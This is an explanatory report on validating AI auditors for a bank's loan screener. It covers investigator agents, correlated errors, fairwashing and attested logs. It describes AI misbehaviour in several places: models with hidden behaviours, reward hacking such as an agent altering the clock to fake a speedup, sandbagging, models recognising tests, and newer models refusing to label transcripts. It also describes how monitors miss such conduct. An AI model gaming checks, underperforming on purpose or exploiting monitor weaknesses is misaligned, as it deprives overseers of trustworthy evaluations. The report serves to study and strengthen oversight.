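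The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each run, it questioned one model, then listed ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper that made the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
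| A helper that made the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that started many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| A way to adjust the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques in the top three rows raised the success rate only when a helper model wrote the prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, about the same as with chat alone.

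Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, succeeding 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, with an average success rate of 22.2%. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

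Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's usefulness and the agent's results the "tool-to-agent gap". One cause is that agents leave tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used the technique. Tools can also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

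The agent can also have the right evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agent concluded that the model was just trying to please the user. A bank should therefore test the whole auditor with its tools attached, since good results for each tool separately don't show that the agent will use the tools well.

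These success rates are generous because the agent had ten guesses. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and a stronger investigator might do much better.

### The effect of background material

An auditor's results can also depend on what it reads before it starts. *Audit tools of the trade*, the October 2026 study in which a codebase sometimes made a Petri auditor less effective, measured this effect in audits for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task by cheating instead of doing it. Three model judges scored each audit from 1 to 10 for how much reward hacking it drew out. The table shows the average scores, almost every one based on 20 audits.

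| Auditor and audited model | No extra material | A codebase | Transcripts of past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing another copy of itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looked almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it, depending on the auditor and what it had read. Scores were higher when auditors read transcripts, which came with a short summary of the benchmark that had produced them. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that the summary alone produced most of the increase. When the researchers described the task differently, the transcripts no longer raised the scores.

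The study has no reference answer for how often these models cheat in ordinary use, so none of the scores is the correct one. A higher score shows that the auditor was better at provoking the behaviour. For the bank, a measured error rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions and background material that was tested. The averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.8 in the last row runs from about 3.7 to 5.9.

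### The pilot on METR's transcripts

METR (2025) created MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work, partly to test how well AI auditors detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). METR's auditors scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of misconduct. The researchers set the threshold so that an auditor flagged 5% of the sound transcripts, about as many false alarms as METR's staff could check. At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

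In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with some of the same models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Over the year, auditors seem to have become better at catching reward hacking but hardly any better at catching sandbagging.

Both detection rates may overstate how well the auditor would do in real use. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the test leaves out any cheating that those methods missed. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then having another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR expects that real sandbagging could be much subtler,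 and that some of it would be impossible to detect from a transcript.

Auditors also missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster than it did. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations".

Labelling errors can also distort the false-alarm rate. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed sound without reviewing are mislabelled. An auditor that never raised a false alarm and caught 80% of the violations among them would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. METR avoided this by scoring auditors only on transcripts that people had reviewed, and a bank should do the same.

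### Whether the results carry over

AuditBench, the study of background material and the transcript pilot all tested whether AI auditors can find misconduct or odd behaviour by a model, not whether they can recognise unfair lending or a breach of privacy. A bank's report shouldn't present the detection rates from these tests as evidence that an auditor can recognise either.

An AI auditor's accuracy at detecting cheating probably differs from its accuracy at detecting bias or privacy breaches. Cheating often leaves a suspicious line of code or a revealing thought in the agent's transcript. A biased loan decision may look reasonable by itself, and the bias may appear only when the auditor compares thousands of decisions. Whether a disclosure breaches privacy can depend on what the people involved had agreed to, which the log may not include.

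Knowing privacy rules doesn't ensure that an AI auditor can reliably detect breaches of them. On two sets of privacy scenarios, Jev answered questions about the norms almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98 (guessing gives 0.5). Its AUC for detecting actual breaches was only 0.73 and 0.64, partly because one set was labelled using a very literal rule.

To show that the pilot's results carry over, someone would have to run the same kind of test with fairness or privacy violations, using the evidence that the auditor will have in practice. The violations should be as small as real ones, such as a 3-point gap in approval rates rather than a planted rule that rejects every Hindu applicant, which would be too easy to detect. The sound cases should include some that look bad but are lawful, such as a policy that rejects many applicants from one group because of their debts. The experts who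 set the reference answers would also have to agree reasonably well about what the criterion requires.

Arcuschin and colleagues' test with planted biases is a start, although those biases were probably much stronger than natural ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank's auditor detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of records that contain none. The bank gives it 100,000 records, of which 1% contain violations.

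| | Violations | Sound records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 flags, 800 are right, or about 14%. The auditor wrongly flags a small share of the sound records, but sound records outnumber violations 99 to 1. The bank should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look at a record, not as a finding against anyone.

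If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 479 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% while keeping the same detection rate would reduce the number of false flags to 495, and 62% of all flags would be right.

Only about 0.2% of the unflagged records contain violations, compared with 1% of all records. But that still leaves 200 violations that the bank won't find by checking only the flagged records.

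### Estimating how common violations are

The bank may only want to know what share of its records contain violations. The flag rate of 5.75% is much too high, but the bank can correct it if it knows the auditor's error rates. Flags come from both violations and sound records, so

flag rate = detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

where prevalence is the true share of violations. Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

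prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the bank, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct.

If the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of (0.0575 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 2.3%. That one-percentage-point difference more than doubles the estimate. At 6%, the formula would give a negative prevalence.

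The correction works much better when violations are common. If 20% of records contained violations, the auditor would flag 20% of all records. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would then raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion that AI auditors are useful for estimating prevalence therefore seems right for common problems, but not for rare ones unless the bank knows the false-alarm rate very precisely.

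### How precise the estimate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the auditor's error rates as well as in the flag rate. Let p be the flag rate among n records, θ the estimated prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The bank measured d on m₁ known violations and f on m₀ known sound cases. The variance of the estimate is approximately

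[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on each side. Their full method also makes a small adjustment for limited samples. If the bank had tested the auditor on 100 violations and 500 sound cases, its estimate would be 1% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 sound cases, the margin would fall to 0.6 points. Adding more violations would barely narrow the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot test to decide how many cases of each kind to label.

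Labelling 10,000 sound cases is a lot of work, and the bank might get a better estimate without the auditor. If people checked 10,000 records chosen at random and found violations in 1% of them, the margin of error would be only 0.2 percentage points. The correction saves work mainly if the bank can measure the auditor's error rates once and reuse them.

Reusing an AI auditor's error rates from one model to audit another is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. It accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for the other. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the error rates measured on one of them gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

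A small gap also magnifies errors, because the correction divides by it. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves a low prevalence estimate by about 1.3 points when the gap is 0.75, and by about 10 points when it is 0.1. Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels for a sample of the audited system's own outputs and uses the judge's labels on the rest to refine the estimate. To use it, the bank would have people label a sample of this screener's records instead of borrowing error rates from an audit of another system.

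The formula also assumes that records are independent, but one customer or one faulty rule may produce many of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole research papers instead of individual comments when calculating its intervals. A bank could similarly resample customers instead of individual records.

### A perfect score on a small test

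If an auditor finds all 60 flaws in a test, its measured miss rate is 0%. But an auditor with a true miss rate of 5% would find all 60 about 4.6% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. With 95% confidence, the test can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 5%.

An auditor that catches all n flaws in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 flaws without a single miss. If the 60 flaws were divided equally among fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, each principle would have only 15, and even with a perfect score the auditor could be missing 18% of the violations of any one of them.

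The calculation also assumes that real violations resemble the planted ones. Testing the auditor on a thousand planted biases about religion wouldn't show whether it can find one about age.

### A minimum validation record

The bank should record how it tested its AI auditor in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Set-up | The auditor's model version, instructions, tools and background material |
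| Reference answers | Who labelled the cases or planted the flaws, the size of the flaws, and how often the experts disagreed |
| Errors per principle | Detection and false-alarm rates for each criterion, with the number of cases and a confidence interval |
| Errors per group | The same rates for each group of people the audit is meant to protect |
| Repeat runs | How often the auditor changes its finding when it examines the same case again |
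| Changed wording | How often the finding changes when someone rewrites the instructions or documents without changing their meaning |
| Fresh cases | Results on cases that nobody used to develop or adjust the auditor |
| Revalidation | The date of the last test, and the changes that require a new one |

An auditor's accuracy needs to be reported separately for each criterion because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three model judges checked replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the model and criterion. Averages can also hide differences between groups. An auditor that found 90% of planted biases against Muslim applicants and 60% of those against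 Sikh applicants would have a respectable average of 75% but protect Sikh applicants poorly.

A single clean result is weak evidence that a model has no problems, because an AI auditor can miss the same problem on most runs. When it could only chat with one model, the AuditBench agent found the model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A bank that ran this audit once would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

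Any change to the auditor's model, instructions or tools should trigger a new test, and so should a major change to the screener. Test results go out of date quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models detect errors in policy research papers. The first reasoning models detected about 30% of the errors, and 18 months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. However, their figure for how many reported errors were genuine is for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching false-alarm figure for Codex 5.6 Sol.

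An update can also make an auditor unusable. Hall and Thompson tried to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 in their pilot, but both refused to label the transcripts when given the prompt that had worked for the other models.

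## Checking that the auditor is independent and the evidence genuine

An AI auditor can do well on every validation case and still miss what is wrong with the bank's loan screener. If both run on the same model, the auditor may accept the screener's mistakes because it would make the same ones. If the bank controls the auditor, it may rerun the audit with more lenient instructions until the result is clean. The auditor may also reason correctly from logs that somebody has edited.

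### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose the screener and the auditor each misjudge 20% of a set of difficult applications, for example by treating regular gifts to a temple as a sign of money trouble. The worst cases are those that both misjudge, because nothing alerts the bank to them.

Let p be each system's chance of a mistake and r the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Unrelated mistakes would overlap on p² of the cases. The overlap can't exceed p, so the most it can rise above that level is p − p², or p(1 − p). The correlation is the fraction of this possible rise that actually occurs:

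r = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Both wrong | Share of the screener's mistakes that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is (1 − p)(1 − r). An auditor that judges 80% of all cases correctly may therefore catch only 40% of this screener's mistakes.

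Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for systems with different error rates:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the bank can choose between two auditors for this screener. The first misjudges 10% of cases, but its mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the screener's, so it and the screener are both wrong on 8% of cases. The second misjudges 20%, but with a correlation of only 0.1, it and the screener are both wrong on 5.6%, so the less accurate auditor is the better choice here. A very accurate auditor would be the better choice whatever the correlation, because it and the screener can't both be wrong more often than the auditor is wrong.

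Correlated mistakes also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. If each case has only two possible answers and each system is wrong 20% of the time, they agree on 68% of cases when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0 and on 84% when it is 0.5. The share of those agreements that are wrong rises from about one in 17 to one in seven.

People at the bank should therefore check a random sample of the cases where the auditor agreed with the screener, as well as the disagreements. With r = 0.5, a sample of 200 would contain about 29 mistakes. The reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the auditor's, because otherwise they may adopt it. They can still miss the same hard cases as the models, and they can't check many records.

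### Nine judges and about two votes

Adding more auditors may not solve the bank's problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

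The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of unrelated judges whose average would be as stable as the panel's:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

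The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual error patterns but unrelated mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

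This task is very different from auditing a bank. The test deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. That can't explain all of the shared mistakes, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it had 1.99 effective votes.

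Several models judging the same material therefore probably provide far fewer independent opinions than there are models. The figure of 2.18 comes from this panel and task, though, and Kohli expects that correlations may differ in open-ended work such as code review. Auditors that each design their own tests might make more varied mistakes, but they might also all rely on the same misleading log.

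Kohli estimates that groups of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the study's three sets of sentences. The comparison is rough because it draws ten of each item's 100 labels at random instead of following the same ten people throughout. It still gives some support to using human reviewers as the second opinion.

### Does a different model family help?

Choosing an auditor from another company seems to help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes are substantially more correlated among models that share a developer or base model. In Kohli's panel, however, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

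Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. A bank that upgraded both the screener and the auditor might get fewer mistakes, but the two models could have a larger share of them in common.

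Gorbett and colleagues measured how much using models from different families reduces the overlap. They paired 15 open models and tested them on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

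The improvement was small because only about half of the overlap came from correlation. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, which switching to another model family doesn't necessarily lower. Particular pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. The bank should therefore measure the pair it plans to use by giving the screener's model and the auditor the same labelled cases and counting the mistakes they share.

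Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labelled cases. They put a claim and its opposite to both models separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the test. It can't catch models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

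The bank could ask both systems, in separate conversations, whether a rejection followed the lending policy and whether it broke the policy. The two questions have to be exact opposites, but if the policy doesn't cover the case, "no" to both could be correct.

Some checks can be done without a second model. A program can count how often the screener's decision changes between paired cases without evaluating gifts to temples itself, so it can't share any bias the screener has about them. The person who wrote the program may still have chosen the wrong comparison.

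### Judges that favour familiar answers

A model may also overrate text that resembles its own, such as the reasons written by a screener built on a related model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that when models ranked their own and other models' answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Because the outside judges ranked the same answers, the quality of a model's answer cannot explain the difference. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names is unlikely to help much.

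The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested one judge from each of four open model families on pairs of answers written by other models. Each family's answers got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Answers from Qwen models, for example, received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others.

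Simply comparing a judge's verdicts on its own model's answers with its verdicts on other models' answers would have been misleading. The Qwen judge would have looked strongly biased, largely because Qwen's answers were better. The Yi judge would have looked unbiased, because Yi's weaker answers would have hidden its preference for them.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' text. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

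Labels can also bias a judge. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, and the researchers attached other models' names to them at random. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "gpt-4o" 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled with its own company's models on a set of everyday requests, but not on the proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices.

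Instructing the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias, because only the names could have caused it. Leaving out the names wouldn't remove a preference for a familiar style. The bank can reduce that risk by having the auditor assess each application and decision before it reads the screener's reasons. These experiments tested choices between answers, so they don't show how often such a preference would change an audit finding.

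### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence instead of declaring it independent or not. Their protocol gives three separate grades.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The audited system, because the evidence is its own account |
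| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, who can edit the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by creating a false record at the start |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and not the route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced the records |

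The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the bank's internal audit team examined the screener with an agent built on the same model and read ordinary logs, the grades would be 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade would be 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, has to sign the conclusion.

The argument for using the lowest grade as the overall grade is that a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved pass. For example, a regulator's auditor (grade 3) with entirely separate components (grade 3) could still be reading editable logs (grade 1). The average of 2.3 looks strong even though an operator could have deleted the records that mattered, so an overall grade of 1 is more accurate.

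The rule works less well when two audits have different weaknesses. Suppose the bank can choose between these:

- **An internal team** with separate components and records from secure hardware. Its grades are 1, 3 and 3, so its overall grade is 1.
- **An outside firm**, paid by the bank, with another vendor's model and logs that nobody can change later. Its grades are 2, 2 and 2, so its overall grade is 2.

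The rule favours the outside firm, but Ghanem and Al-Bander's own mathematical model favours the internal team. In the model, the team finds and reports 51.6% of the faults that are hardest for it to detect, compared with 45.8% for the firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander ran no audits to get these figures, which depend heavily on the values they assumed.

| Calculated result | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
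| The internal team above finds and reports 51.6% of such faults | 5% of the auditor's misses have a cause in common with the screener's; the team reports 60% of what it finds |
| The outside firm finds and reports 45.8% | 46% of its misses have a common cause, a value derived from Kohli's panel; the firm reports 90% of what it finds |
| An internal team with the screener's model family and ordinary logs finds and reports 5.9% of the faults those logs could reveal | 90% of its misses have a common cause; the team reports 60% of what it finds |
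| An audit that relies on editable logs never detects that an operator rewrote them | The rewriting leaves no trace anywhere else |

All of these figures also assume that each system misses 10% of faults. If the internal team reported only half of what it found, its result would fall from 51.6% to about 43%, and the outside firm's would be higher. Ghanem and Al-Bander also vary their assumptions, which moves the 5.9% between 2.0% and 15.7%. Under a more cautious assumption about separate components, the internal team's 51.6% drops to 30.6%. They warn readers not to treat any of these values as expected detection rates.

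The case shows that the overall grade hides information the bank needs, though it doesn't show which audit the bank should buy. The internal team's managers might suppress a finding, which the bank could address by having findings sent directly to its board. The outside firm is more likely to miss a fault. The bank should publish all three grades and use the lowest one to decide what to fix.

### When the owner shows auditors a fairer system

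An owner can deceive even an independent auditor by presenting a fairer system than the one customers use. Researchers call this fairwashing. Suppose the bank gives its auditor a special connection for submitting test applications. The bank could route those applications to a version of the screener that ignores religion, while still using the original for real customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that advance notice makes this easier, because a company can install a fairer model before the audit and remove it afterwards.

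Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that an auditor who relies only on the owner's connection can't detect this substitution. If the substitute's answers meet the fairness threshold, they can look exactly like those of an honest, fair system. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the auditor would only be measuring the substitute more precisely.

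The current version of their paper cites a discrepancy that researchers found between TikTok's official data connection and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Nobody could have noticed the discrepancy without a second source, though it doesn't prove deception on its own.

Their remedy is to compare the owner's answers with a source the owner doesn't control. For the bank, this could be the decision letters of 200 recent applicants who agree to share them. The auditor resubmits those applications through the bank's connection and counts the decisions that differ from the letters. Some will differ for innocent reasons, such as an applicant misremembering a detail. If that happens 6% of the time, an honest bank would produce about 12 mismatches.

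If the bank's substitute system changes a share g of these decisions, the expected mismatch rate is

0.94 × g + 0.06 × (1 − g)

With g = 10%, the expected mismatch rate is 14.8%, or about 30 mismatches in 200. That is more than five standard deviations above the 12 expected from an honest bank. The auditor has to estimate the honest bank's 6% rate from its own information, because a dishonest bank could claim that 15% is normal.

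Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on census records, where the second source gave people's names but not their gender. A program that guessed gender from names was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation with 750 queries, 127 of them for cross-checking. The applicants who volunteer their letters may also be unusual. A real change to the screener between the letter and the test can look like manipulation.

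The auditor can also submit invented applications through the public form without telling the bank which ones they are, so the bank can't easily give them special treatment. The bank might still recognise them from repeated addresses or odd combinations of details. The auditor may also need legal permission to submit them.

### Pooled audits with dishonest members

Several organisations can combine small audits into a large one, but this creates another opportunity for fairwashing. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, from October 2026, describes a system in which each organisation queries the audited model with its own private records. Each sends the others only four counts: the number of people in each of two groups and the number in each group who got a positive decision.

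A member can invent its counts. Suppose the honest members together find that a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 450 of 1,000 in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. A dishonest member claims to have tested 500 more applicants from the second group and found that the lender approved all of them. The second group's approval rate becomes 950 out of 1,500, or 63.3%. The gap is now 3.3 points in the other direction, which is within a tolerance of 5 points.

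Discarding unusual reports isn't a good defence, because an honest member may serve an unusual population. The researchers instead have members report in rounds and compare each member's latest counts with that member's own earlier ones. An honest member draws from the same records every time, so its reports should stay similar. A dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out what the others find. If a report is S standard deviations away from the member's earlier pattern, it gets a weight of

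1 / (1 + S)²

A report that is four standard deviations away therefore counts for one twenty-fifth of its normal weight.

The researchers tested this on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They combined 20 honest members with 1 to 19 dishonest ones and set the tolerance at 5 points.

| Method of combining reports | Audits in which the unfair model passed |
|---|---|
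| Adding all the counts | 97% |
| Dropping the highest and lowest results and averaging the rest | 41% |
| Taking the median | 24% |
| Weighting each member by its consistency | 3% |

With no defence, two dishonest members could make the model pass every time. With the consistency weights, a model with a gap of 15 or 27 points never passed, even when 19 of the 39 members were dishonest. A model with a gap of 6.3 points still passed in 20% of those audits, because a small distortion could bring its gap within the tolerance.

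The defence relies on the strong assumptions that dishonest members don't coordinate with one another, though each may work with the model's owner, and that the owner treats audit queries like any others. It therefore doesn't protect against an owner who uses a substitute system to answer audit queries. A member that tells the same lie in every round also looks consistent, although it can't adapt the lie to what the honest members report.

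### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently during an audit even if its owner didn't intend it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If they then behave differently, the audit results no longer show how they behave in ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activations. Its AUC was above 0.7 for each of the six models tested, where guessing gives 0.5. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that they treat people differently as a result.

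It is also hard to establish that a model doesn't recognise when it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that a question that reveals this recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another. The models' rankings also changed depending on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use.

In the bank's case, the auditor should make test applications from real ones and submit them by the normal route. It can then compare the results with the screener's past decisions on similar applications. If the screener is noticeably fairer in the test, the auditor should report the difference, even if it can't tell whether the model or the bank caused it.

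### Submitted text that tries to sway the auditor

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from people or systems with an interest in the result. An application, a log entry or the screener's written reasons may contain text intended to influence the auditor, which a language model can wrongly treat as an instruction. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that text that deceives the audited system will tend to deceive an auditor from the same model family.

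The bank should configure the auditor to treat everything submitted to it as material to examine rather than instructions to follow, and to send a person any text that comments on the audit. The bank should also calculate approval rates with a conventional program, which won't follow instructions in the submitted text. These measures are not a complete defence, because a misleading passage can look like an ordinary explanation.

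### What attested evidence can prove

The bank can make its logs harder to falsify by sending an outside party a digital fingerprint of each day's file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. Comparing the codes would therefore reveal changes made after the fingerprint was sent, but not false entries that were already in the file.

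Attested evidence offers more protection. The screener runs inside secure hardware that isolates it from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and the hardware signs a statement of which software it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes what the recipient checks:

- The signature traces back to the maker of the processor.
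- The software's fingerprint matches a version that the recipient trusts.
- The statement contains a fresh random number that the recipient supplied, so it can't be an old statement sent again.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware for the audit itself. The model, the audit program and the test data go into the secure environment, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public register. Customers can later verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. A bank that secretly kept using another screener would fail that check, so the method also addresses fairwashing, provided customers or a regulator perform the check.

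These guarantees are limited. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that secure hardware "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". A valid signature on a rejection shows that the approved version of the screener produced it, not that the rejection was fair. If the bank alters an application before it reaches the hardware, the screener's decision on the altered version will still have a valid signature. The guarantees also depend on nobody having broken the hardware's own protections.

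A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A signature on the shortened copy would still have been valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, which set of cases the record came from and what it left out.

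The bank's auditor can test for missing entries by comparing the log with a record kept outside it. If the bank posted 40,000 decision letters in six months but the signed log contains only 37,500 decisions, the auditor has to ask about the other 2,500, even if every signature is valid.

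## Reporting the result and deciding who may rely on it

If the auditor can't account for 2,500 of the bank's 40,000 decisions, it has to disclose the gap in its report, because most people who rely on the audit will never see the logs. Rejected applicants, regulators and other banks considering buying the same screener can judge it only by the report.

### What the report should contain

A California law signed in September 2026 provides a useful starting list. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report has to include:

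- the scope and objectives
- the results, with the documents that support them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the audited organisation followed its own safety standards
- the limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

The list doesn't include the auditor's error rates or a description of any AI system that did the work. Readers of an AI-run audit need both, so its report should have more detail:

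| Part of the report | What to include |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Its exact wording and tolerance, who approved it, and when |
| Audited system | The version, instructions and tools, and the dates of the tests |
| Access | What the auditor could query or read, and who supplied it |
| Evidence for each finding | The test results, log entries or passages behind it, and whether each record is complete |
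| AI auditor | Its model version, full instructions and tools |
| Error rates | Detection and false-alarm rates for this criterion, with the number of test cases |
| Independence | Separate grades for control, shared components and evidence |
| Not examined | Products, groups and kinds of harm that the audit left out |
| Challenges | How to dispute a finding, and who decides the dispute |

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want a false-alarm rate in the report wherever somebody has measured the auditor's performance.

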